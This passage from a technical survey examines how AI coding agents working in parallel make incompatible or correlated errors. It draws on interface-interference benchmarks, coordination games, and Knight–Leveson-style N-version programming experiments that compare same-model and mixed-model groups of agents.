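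Parnas would probably have objected to how the experiment divides the work. The researcher assigned the methods of each class alternately to the two agents. Because those methods use the same data, both agents depended on the same storage format. If each agent had written a whole class, most choices about how to store the data would have affected only one agent's code, and the specification could have left them out.

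### Detecting a conflict and repairing it

The researcher also wrote a program that compares the two halves before joining them and reports conflicts, such as a field that is a list in one half and a dictionary in the other. When the agents had only names and inputs, 29 of the 30 tasks it flagged failed at least half of their tests, but it missed 14 other failures. When they had full descriptions, only 10 of the 23 flagged tasks failed. The program can't detect when two agents both use dictionaries but label the entries differently.

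The researcher used 53 tasks to test whether these reports help with repairs. In each task, another agent merged halves that the steered pair had written from names and inputs alone.

| What the merging agent received | Without a conflict report | With a conflict report |
|---|---|---|
| Names and inputs only | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Full descriptions | 88.9% | 82.3% |

Restoring the full descriptions added 36 points, while the conflict reports added nothing. A conflict report can show that one half uses a list and the other a dictionary, but not which one the class is supposed to use.

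A single agent with the full descriptions scored 88.3%, almost the same as the merging agent, so the merging agent could have ignored both halves and written the class itself. The recovery therefore doesn't show that a good specification can make two incompatible halves work together, only that one agent with all the information can do the job, which the first experiment had already established.

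### When an interface changes during the work

Even a complete specification can go out of date while agents are relying on it. Suppose the web shop reads its prices from a database. One agent adds a cache, which stores recent prices, and makes the existing update function clear it. Another agent, working from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without a conflict. But the new function doesn't clear the cache, so when it lowers a price from $100 to $80, the shop keeps charging $100.

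This example is adapted from Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, who built a benchmark called STALE to measure such failures. They run the same tests three times: with the first change alone, with the second alone, and with both. If F₁ and F₂ are the sets of tests that fail with each change alone, and F₁₂ is the set that fails with both, then

interference = number of tests in F₁₂ that are in neither F₁ nor F₂.

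Each change must also pass the tests for its own task, and the agents' edits to the tests don't count. At first, the researchers ran both tasks' tests on the combined changes but only a task's own tests on each separate change, so a change that broke the other task's test by itself looked like interference.

For one part of the benchmark, Xia and colleagues took 12 small functions from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A script changed each function by renaming it, adding a required input or altering the form of its result. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 wrote new code that used the old version. For example, the script renamed "phone2numeric" to "phone_to_numeric", so GPT-5.5's code called a function that no longer existed. This function converts the letters in a phone number to digits. The combined code showed interference in 105 of 108 runs (97%).

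The researchers then repeated the runs with a short message to the agent that described the finished change, and 89 of the 108 runs (82%) succeeded. Some of the other runs failed because the agent also edited the changed function, which caused a merge conflict. These messages were complete, accurate and on time, unlike many that agents send each other in shared repositories, so a working team would probably succeed less often.

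Xia and colleagues also tested 417 pairs of real Django *pull requests*, proposed changes that other developers review before accepting. Agents redid both changes in each pair separately, starting from the same version of the code. Only one of 834 runs showed interference.

The two rates differ because of how the researchers obtained the tasks. In the constructed tasks, a script broke a function that the agent had to use, so the agent was almost certain to fail unless someone told it about the change. The real pull requests had already passed review, and developers may have adjusted them to fit together. The researchers also excluded pairs whose original edits caused a merge conflict, which removed about 36% of the candidates in a typical batch. A run counted as interference only if both agents solved their own tasks.

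The failure rate is 97% when a clash is built in, and one in 834 for changes that people had already made compatible. The rate in current practice could be anywhere between these two figures. To measure it, researchers would need records of agents' parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

The failure with the renamed function would have happened even if the copies guessed alike. The agent used the right name for the code it had seen, and it could not have inferred from habits it shared with another copy that the name had changed.

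### Written records in place of conversation

Agents can also write parts of the specification as they work. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, a paper from October 2026, tested teams whose agents can't send each other free-form messages. A leader divides a project into modules and assigns them to three workers, who exchange only two kinds of records, or artifacts:

- **Findings** are facts about the code, each linked to the place where it applies. When another worker opens a matching file, the *harness*, the software that runs the agents, shows it the finding.
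- **Contracts** list the names, inputs and outputs that a module offers to the rest of the program. The harness turns a contract into placeholder code, so other workers can refer to the module before it exists. It also rejects a finished module that visibly breaks its contract. If a contract changes, the workers who depend on it can't finish until they have read the new version.

The last rule addresses the problem in STALE, because a worker that relied on "phone2numeric" would have to read about the new name. The worker would still have to update its own code.

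Xue and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks in which agents build a Python project from a written description. On average, teams using records passed 52% of the tests, a single agent 47%, and teams using free messages about 41%. The teams using records were 16.5% faster than those using messages, but they generated 46% more tokens than a single agent. The advantage over a single agent was small for the strongest model. On the largest benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68% as a team using records, 65% as a single agent, and 51% as a team using messages.

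These results support the combination of records, checks and automatic reminders. They don't show that conversation is harmful, because no team had both records and free messages. The contract check covers only the form of the code. A contract might specify that a function returns a number but not whether that number is in cents or dollars, and either version would pass.

The study also found that copies of one model can make incompatible choices without steering. Xue and colleagues had a language model label the work of teams of Claude Opus 4.6 agents that had a common plan and could message each other freely. Rework caused by incompatible decisions, such as mismatched inputs or data structures, took up 22.2% of the tokens. The researchers checked 50 of the labeled events and agreed with all of them, though this can't reveal how many the labeling missed. They did not label a mixed-model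 team, which might have needed even more rework.

### Do copies choose compatible conventions?

Copies of one model agree more often than different models do on questions with no right answer, but how often they agree depends on the model and the prompt. When Ballestero and colleagues asked models to name a city or a color without rewarding them for matching, the share of copies' answers that matched ranged from 28% for one small DeepSeek model to 92% for Gemma3-27B. Asking the models to think thoroughly lowered the average from 57% to 45%. Giving them different personas also reduced agreement, so assigning roles such as "billing specialist" might do the same in a programming team. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised agreement by less than two percentage points, even when matching earned a reward.

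In a different game, the same information made things worse. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), one player saw a cat or a dog and another guessed which it was. A correct guess earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. The first player could turn on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to show the second player the animal. The rules didn't say whether the light meant "cat" or "dog", so players without a shared convention did best by showing the animal.

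Gemini 3 Pro always used the light to mean "cat", which worked with a copy of itself but failed with GPT-5.2, which took the light to mean "dog". Most models had no consistent convention. In the first player's role, GPT-5.2 paid to show the animal about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it acted as if the two shared a convention, though they didn't. It paid only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner couldn't tell which animal it was.

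Newer models do better when they can write and test code. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write programs that play cooperative games with partners written in separate sessions. In a cooking game and a card game called Yokai, two programs from separate sessions of one model often scored nearly as well together as one program did with itself. Programs written by different models were also largely compatible, so sharing a model was not essential. The best mixed pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1.

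This compatibility depended partly on the goal. When asked for programs that did well only with themselves, the more capable models wrote more specialized ones, which lost more points when paired with a separately written program. An agent trying to pass its own module's tests may be closer to this case, since it isn't rewarded for choosing a convention that others would expect.

Chirra and colleagues also tested the effect of writing conventions down. Their agents played Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Some agents received a guide to the conventions that a group of human players uses. The table shows average scores out of 25, without and with the guide. The bot in the last column follows those conventions.

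| Model that wrote the program | With another program by the same model | With the bot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.7 → 18.3 | 7.4 → 18.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.4 → 19.1 | 12.4 → 18.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.4 → 21.1 | 12.1 → 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 → 20.8 | 14.9 → 20.3 |

The guide raised the score by 5 to 11 points with the bot, but changed it by less than 2 when the same model had written both programs. We would expect this if copies need less written down. But the bot isn't a language model, and its conventions are exactly the ones in the guide. A program by a different model might have been almost as easy to play with as one by the same model. The agents also knew the complete rules of the game, whereas agents that write software often have to guess what the program is supposed to do.

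An older experiment had a similar result. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), players earned the most if they all took a risky option together. Without messages, groups of models from four different families never did this, while groups from the same family did so 52.2% of the time. Same-family groups always succeeded when they could send one-word messages. A little communication mattered more than being from the same family, although this game tests trust between players as much as shared conventions.

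### The missing comparison

To test the claim directly, researchers could give the same incomplete specification to same-model and mixed-model pairs, with no instructions about data structures. For two models, A and B, there are four pairs: AA, BB, AB and BA, where the first letter is the model that writes the first half. The advantage of using copies is then

(AA + BB)/2 − (AB + BA)/2,

where each pair of letters stands for that pair's score. Each model writes each half equally often on both sides of the subtraction, so a difference in skill between the models should largely cancel out.

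Repeating this at the four levels of detail in *The Specification Gap* would show how much less of the interface must be written down when the agents are copies of one model. If copies do better because they make similar guesses, their advantage should be largest when the agents have only names and inputs, and should shrink as the specification leaves fewer choices open. Counting failures the way STALE does would distinguish those caused by incompatible halves from those caused by a half that was already faulty.

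No published experiment appears to have done this. *The Specification Gap* used one model for both agents and steered them toward different choices. In STALE, the other change came from a script or, for the real pull requests, from the same model. Xue and colleagues tried running the leader on a different model from the workers, but all the workers used the same one. Such an experiment need not be expensive, since the main run of *The Specification Gap* with Claude Sonnet 4 cost less than $5.

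The tests would have to come from someone who knows what the specification was supposed to mean, because a third copy of the model might make the same wrong guess as the first two.

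## The Knight–Leveson experiment and its repetition with coding agents

Comparing several versions of a program can expose errors without anyone writing down the right answers. Several programmers each write the whole program separately, and all the versions run on the same inputs. Wherever the outputs differ, at least one version is wrong. In the late 1970s, Chen and Avizienis proposed using this redundancy permanently in critical software. In their method, *N-version programming*, N versions process every input and the system acts on the majority's answer.

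A group of three versions fails only when at least two of them are wrong. If each version fails on a share p of the inputs and the failures are independent, the group fails on a share 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.001, that is about three inputs in a million. If all three versions fail on the same inputs, the group still fails on one input in a thousand, so the two extra versions do not improve reliability.

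Supporters also hoped to save on testing by running two versions on a huge number of inputs and treating agreement as a sign of correctness. Engineers were already relying on separately written programs by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310 used two to control its flaps, and a railway system in Gothenburg turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

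Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write their own version of the same program, which was part of an imaginary missile defense system. The program receives up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and then decides whether to launch an interceptor.

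The students worked from the same specification, and an earlier experiment had helped remove ambiguities from it. They wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each received 15 worked examples and a function for comparing numbers with limited precision, so that harmless rounding differences would not look like failures. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have filtered out faults that several programs shared.

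Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and checked their outputs against a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values was wrong. Each input represented an unusual radar event, and if one happened every ten minutes, a million would take about 20 years.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But they often failed together. A *coincident failure* is an input on which two or more versions fail. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the probabilities that no program fails and that exactly one fails are

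P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇) and P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

The expected number of coincident failures in a million tests is then 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁). With the failure rates of the 27 programs, this comes to 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number.

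The results were even further from the prediction when three or more programs failed at once. If the programs failed independently, their failure rates imply that this would happen about once in two million tests. It happened 704 times in one million, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Students learning the same bad habits from the same teachers can't fully explain this, because programs from different universities also failed together. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine did so on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent.

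### Shared mistakes and shared difficulties

Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180° case. Because the rest of their code differed, this mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, but the first program failed every time the second did.

Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but the cosine changes very slowly near 0°, so two different angles can have cosines that are equal at limited precision. All four programs had this fault, but it made two of them fail on the same input only eight times. A shared misconception therefore does not always cause many coincident failures.

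Different mistakes can also produce coincident failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to the code and found apparently unrelated errors that caused failures on the same inputs. Some inputs were difficult for several parts of a solution. For example, three points that are almost in a line might expose a rounding error in one program and a missing case in another.

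About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that this may be partly because compilers and tests tend to catch the slips that only one person makes. The same could be true of agents that test their own code before handing it over. Blind spots would then cause a larger share of the remaining errors than of the errors in a first draft.

### The dispute over the result

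Avizienis and three former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics' main evidence was an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams wrote flight control software. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before their programs were accepted, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that a voting system compares outputs, not faults, and that different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA researchers had not published failure rates or a test of independence, so their results could not contradict the 1986 finding.

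Avizienis also blamed a "casual programming process" and argued that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the programs were right on 99.93% of inputs on average, better than any UCLA programs with published failure rates. The 1986 specification was six pages long, compared with 64 at UCLA, and the critics inferred that it left little room for diversity. Knight and Leveson thought the longer document left less room, because it prescribed the algorithms.

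Critics also objected that the programmers were students. The programmers at UCLA were students too. One Irvine student with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with none, but one case doesn't rule out that professionals would have made fewer or different mistakes.

A later NASA experiment is more persuasive than any of these arguments. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of another program, using a method much like UCLA's. The team that analyzed the versions included Kelly, one of the critics, and also found that the failures were not independent.

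Voting still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. In their reply, they give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, or about 700 and 40 failures per million inputs. The failure rates of the single programs imply that voting would have reduced failures to about one per million if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that the average for groups of three hides wide variation, and some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

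Airbus used separately written programs in the A320. Boeing chose not to in the 777, because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee, at NASA, had already given a reason to expect such results in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They treat writing a program as a random draw from all the versions programmers might produce. Let q(x) be the probability that a version drawn this way fails on input x. For the payment program described at the start, q would be close to zero for most dates and much higher for 29 February 2100.

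Now draw two versions separately. For any particular input x, neither version's result affects the other's, so both fail with probability q(x)². For a randomly chosen input, the probability is the mean of q². Since the variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean,

P(both fail) = (mean of q)² + variance of q.

The first term is the prediction under independence. The second is positive unless every input is equally difficult, in which case it is zero. So when difficulty varies, even programmers who never communicate will produce versions that fail together more often than independence predicts.

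Suppose a version fails with probability 0.5 on a tenth of the inputs and never on the others:

- The mean of q is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so one version fails on 5% of inputs.
- Under independence, two versions would both fail on 0.05² = 0.25%.
- The mean of q² is 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, so both actually fail on 2.5%, ten times as many.
- The difference, 2.25%, is the variance of q.

If the first version fails, the input must be one of the difficult ones, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 5% to 50%. The correlation r from the earlier arithmetic for two checkers is the variance divided by p(1 − p). With p = 0.05, r is about 0.47.

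Voting helps only on inputs where most versions would be right. In the next table, the difficult inputs stay at a tenth of the total, while the chance that a version fails on them varies.

| Chance of failing on a difficult input | One version fails on | Majority of three fails on | Majority of a very large group fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 70% | 7% | 7.8% | 10% |

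In the last row, each added pair of versions makes the result worse, although a single version is right on 93% of inputs. A low overall failure rate therefore doesn't guarantee that voting will help. If no input makes more than half of the versions fail, voting improves reliability on average, but it may take far more versions than expected. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, single versions fail on two inputs in 10,000 and the target is fewer than one failure in a billion. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but when inputs vary in difficulty it takes 17, even though no input makes more than a tenth of the versions fail.

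The probability model applies directly to versions produced by repeated runs of one AI model, where q(x) is the chance that a run fails on x. q(x) is low for a chance slip and near one for a blind spot.

### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow for two methods of development, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. If A and B are the methods and q_A(x) and q_B(x) are their chances of failing on x, then

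P(both fail) = (mean of q_A) × (mean of q_B) + covariance of q_A and q_B.

The covariance is positive if the methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

Suppose each method fails half the time on its own difficult tenth of the inputs. If both methods find the same tenth difficult, both versions fail on 2.5% of inputs, as before. If the difficult inputs half overlap, both fail on 1.25%, and if they don't overlap at all, both never fail together. Independent failures would coincide on 0.25% of inputs, and to do that well the methods could share only a tenth of their difficult inputs.

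For two equally reliable methods, a mixed pair can therefore never do worse on average than a pair from one method. But if method B is much less reliable than method A, two versions from A may fail together less often than one from each. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. When Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance from the 1986 programs, it was positive. The one negative value came from a rather contrived experiment.

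The advantage of mixing can also disappear when three versions vote. Suppose methods A and B always fail on one 5% of the inputs, B and C on another 5%, and A and C on a third 5%. Each method fails on 10% of inputs, but the mixed group fails on all 15%, because two of its three versions fail on each of these inputs. Three versions from a single method would fail on only 10%.

Different language models can naturally serve as the methods in the Littlewood–Miller formula. Whether mixing them helps depends on how much their difficult inputs overlap, and the number of companies involved doesn't measure that overlap.

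### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They used 23 models in five agent systems: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have stronger successors. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

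The agents received the original specification, 15 examples and the comparison function. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a new reference program of their own.

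| | Students, 1986 | Agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per group of three | about 40 | 131 |

More than half of the agents' programs had no failures on these tests, and the average program failed less often than the students' did. This doesn't show that agents are better than professional programmers. Shape of Code notes that later studies with people also had much lower error rates than the 1986 study, whose rates may have been high because its programmers were students.

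The agents' failures were clearly not independent either. Their programs failed together only 3.7 times as often as predicted, compared with ten times for the students' programs, but this ratio is a poor guide to how similar the programs were. The worst program failed so often that it would be expected to fail alongside others by chance on about 85 inputs, which is most of the 115 predicted. Without it, the prediction would be about 30, and the other programs would still have failed together on at least 419 inputs.

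### Programs that failed on exactly the same inputs

Ron and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the failures of two programs for 210 of the 1,128 pairs. In the other pairs, at least one program never failed, so the correlation is undefined. A value of 1 means that both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

| Pairs | With a defined correlation | With identical failures |
|---|---|---|
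| Same agent system | 52 | 34 (65%) |
| Different agent systems | 158 | 87 (55%) |

Failures were also identical in 81 (55%) of the 146 pairs written in different languages. So neither a different agent system nor a different language reliably prevented programs from failing together.

The gap between 65% and 55% is weak evidence that switching systems helps, because the pairs are not independent observations. If 16 programs share the same bug and fail identically, they form 120 identical pairs. The published figures for pairs and groups of three match exactly if, of the 21 faulty programs, 16 failed on the same 419 inputs and no others, and two more failed on those 419 and some others. The gap would then mostly reflect which systems happened to produce the 16.

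Codex was an exception. All 11 of its programs that passed the first tests also completed the million tests without a failure. The choice of model can therefore matter a great deal, even if switching to another system often doesn't help. But a user who knew this beforehand would have chosen Codex and not needed a vote.

### The wrong circle

Most of the failures involved two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct approach is to find the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many programs instead used the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three. If all the triangle's angles are below 90°, the two circles are the same. If one angle is larger than 90°, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is bigger.

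The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) form a very flat triangle. A circle of radius 5 centered on (5, 0) encloses all three, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the specification allows a radius of 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

A bug that shows up on 419 inputs in a million has about an 8% chance of appearing in 200 random tests, so most programs that contained it passed. The bug appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems, as one would expect if models from different companies have learned the same shortcut.

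A rarer fault resembles the students' mistake with cosines. Two conditions depend on the angle formed by three points, and a program can measure the angle either inside the corner or around the outside. Both give the same answer in exact arithmetic. Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used the outside angle, and the limited-precision comparison made them disagree with the reference program in borderline cases.

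Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This fits the angle problem, where the specification doesn't say which angle to use. It fits the circle problem less well, because whether three points fit inside a circle is a precise question, and the programs tested a different condition. Knight and Leveson had likewise concluded that the wording did not cause the faults their students shared. A clearer specification would remove an ambiguity but might not stop a model from using the wrong formula.

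### What voting gained

The researchers formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of the gain from voting came from a single program. It failed 10,469 times, which is 56% of all failures across the 48 programs, and almost any two partners outvote it. The other 47 programs average 173 failures. If 17 of them all fail on the 419 inputs, as the published figures imply, groups of three drawn from the 47 average about 123 failures. Voting then removes less than a third of the failures instead of two-thirds.

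Voting did little about the circle bug, which almost certainly explains the 419 inputs. If 18 of 48 programs fail on these inputs, a randomly chosen program has a 37.5% chance of failing. A group of three fails when at least two of its members do, which happens in 31% of groups. This is Eckhardt and Lee's model with q = 0.375 on the difficult inputs, close enough to a half that voting barely helps. If 25 of the programs had contained the bug, voting would have slightly increased the failure rate. Voting helped the students' programs much more, reducing failures by about 94%, because it was less common for a large share of them to fail on the same input.

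Comparing programs to find errors would have worked better than letting them vote. Of the 693 pairs of programs in which at least one fails on the 419 inputs, 540 include one that gets them right, so a disagreement would expose the bug in 78% of these pairs. In the other 153, both programs would agree on the wrong answer. Finding one such disagreement would take about 2,400 random inputs on average, and someone would then have to work out which program was right.

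All these figures come from one small geometry problem. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) reports that the gain from combining programs written by language models depends on the specification, the programming language and how the models generate the code. The problem's specification has also been public since the 1980s, so the models may have seen solutions to it in training, including faulty ones.

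Ron and colleagues ran each combination of agent system, model and language only once, which is the study's main limit on the question of copies. Even the "same agent system" pairs usually consist of two different models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiment therefore tests how much variety among agents helps, but without a comparison group of repeated copies. The programs closest to copies are those one model wrote in three languages, and the paper does not report those pairs separately. A direct measurement needs many runs of one model on the same task, as in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026).

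## Same-model and mixed-model groups compared

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, a July 2026 study by Pato Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, includes the repeated runs that the coding-agent experiment lacked. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. For each problem, each model wrote five versions with every combination of five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) and three prompts, for a total of 201,600 programs. The researchers could then compare versions written by copies of one model with versions written by different models, using the same tests.

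The study used GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Most of these models are small or old, and all are well behind today's best, so the study is better evidence about how copies compare with mixed groups than about how often current models fail.

The researchers started with 1,651 problems and dropped those with short solutions, as well as those that nearly all programs passed or nearly all failed, since these reveal little about shared failures. Each remaining problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of 21 *edge cases*, inputs at the limits of what the problem allows, such as the largest permitted size. As in the Knight–Leveson experiment, a program had to pass a few basic tests to be included. About 41% of the programs failed the basic tests, 40%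 passed every test, and 19% failed only some of the later tests.

### Counting shared failures

Two programs that each fail many tests will share some failures by chance. If program i fails Fᵢ of T tests and program j fails Fⱼ, the expected number of shared failures is

E = FᵢFⱼ/T.

Suppose there are 30 tests, and one program fails six and the other five. By chance, they should share 6 × 5/30 = 1 failure. If they share four, that is three more than expected. The *co-failure score* divides this excess by its standard deviation under chance, which is the square root of

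FᵢFⱼ(T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T²(T − 1)).

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.83, so the score is 3/0.83 = 3.6. A score of zero means the programs share as many failures as chance would produce. A negative score means they tend to fail on different tests.

The average score across all pairs of programs was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Some of this doesn't require shared habits, because the formula treats all tests as equally hard, and in Eckhardt and Lee's model, differences in difficulty are enough to make separately written versions fail together. But hard tests are hard for every pair, so the gap between same-model and mixed pairs is more informative than the average. Same-model pairs scored 0.36 higher than mixed pairs on ordinary tests and 0.78 higher on edge cases.

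These two gaps are on slightly different scales. The maximum score, for two programs that fail exactly the same tests, is √(T − 1) for T tests, or 3 for ten tests and about 4.5 for 21. Dividing each score by its maximum gives the ordinary correlation r. On that scale, the gap grows from roughly 0.12 to 0.18, so copies do become more alike on edge cases, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

The gap was widest for some of the strongest models, reaching 1.47 for GPT-OSS on edge cases. Its programs failed on much the same inputs as each other but on different inputs from other models' programs. Pato Nogueira and colleagues think stronger models avoid the simple errors while still repeating errors of their own. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that, on trivia questions, larger models made fewer chance errors but about as many consistent ones.

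The researchers also compared the code itself using CodeBLEU, which measures similarity in words, structure and data flow and has a score of 1 for identical programs. In C++, pairs of programs by the same model averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for pairs by different models.

Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so asking copies of one model to be original is a poor substitute for using another model. One prompt asked for a solution, another asked the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for something unconventional or creative. Programs written from the same prompt scored only 0.02 to 0.03 higher on similarity than programs from different prompts, and 0.03 higher on co-failure in ordinary tests.

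To find the causes, the researchers read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems. One problem asked whether values on a grid were connected. Its 34 faulty programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw: they relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Eleven of the 34 came from the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder. On other problems, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these, and the strongest models wrote none. These repeated flaws are blind spots in the sense used here, and the grid problem shows that programs can share a flaw without failing the same tests.

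### How much of the possible gain voting delivers

The study simulated groups of three and five programs that vote on each test. A group of good programs will do well even if voting adds nothing, so the researchers also calculated *redundancy effectiveness*, the share of the possible gain that voting delivers:

effectiveness = (group's reliability − members' average reliability) / (reliability if failures were independent − members' average reliability).

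For example, suppose the members of a group solve 80% of problems on average. Voting would raise this to 90% if their failures were independent, but the group solves 83%. Voting has added 3 of a possible 10 percentage points, so its effectiveness is 0.3.

| | Effectiveness, same model | Effectiveness, mixed | Reliability, same model | Reliability, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three programs | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
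| Five programs | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

In groups of three, effectiveness was higher for all twelve models when they were grouped with other models than with copies of themselves. This is the clearest evidence so far that copies share more blind spots than different models do. Mixed groups still achieved less than half of the possible gain. A group counted as mixed if it contained at least two different models, so some mixed groups also included copies, and the figures may understate the effectiveness of groups with three different models.

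Same-model groups were nevertheless more reliable, because most of them came from strong models. Suppose that, on one problem, 60 programs from a strong model and 20 from a weak model passed the basic tests. The strong model's programs can form 34,220 groups of three and the weak model's only 1,140, so 97% of the same-model groups come from the strong model. In the mixed groups, only 59% of the programs come from the strong model. The same-model groups would therefore look more reliable even if voting improved their results less.

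Another problem is that the published reliability figures probably reflect a more lenient standard than the study's definition, which counts a program as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Single programs averaged 0.88, but only 68% of the programs that entered the comparison passed every test. The exact effectiveness values are therefore uncertain too, though their direction agrees with the co-failure scores.

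For a user who only wants a working program, the results favor a single strong model. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any two models, and mixed groups of five from this pair reached an effectiveness of 0.69. But GPT-OSS alone reached a reliability of 0.98, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Pairing GPT-OSS with other models didn't improve reliability because they made too many mistakes, even though their mistakes were different.

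### How different the different models are

A mixed group can only be as varied as the available models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another. On the first leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where questions had four options, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

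This matters for voting because two wrong models form a majority only if they give the same answer. The measure leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which the co-failure score captures.

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or when both were more accurate than average. On the first leaderboard, each factor added 5 to 7 percentage points. On the second, a shared company added only about 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

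More accurate models agree more on wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues suggest this is because models are converging. They point to research showing that different models represent text internally in similar ways. The questions themselves may also be part of the reason. As models improve, they stop missing the easy questions, so a growing share of the questions they still miss have a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) reports seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, so they can't explain most of the agreement.

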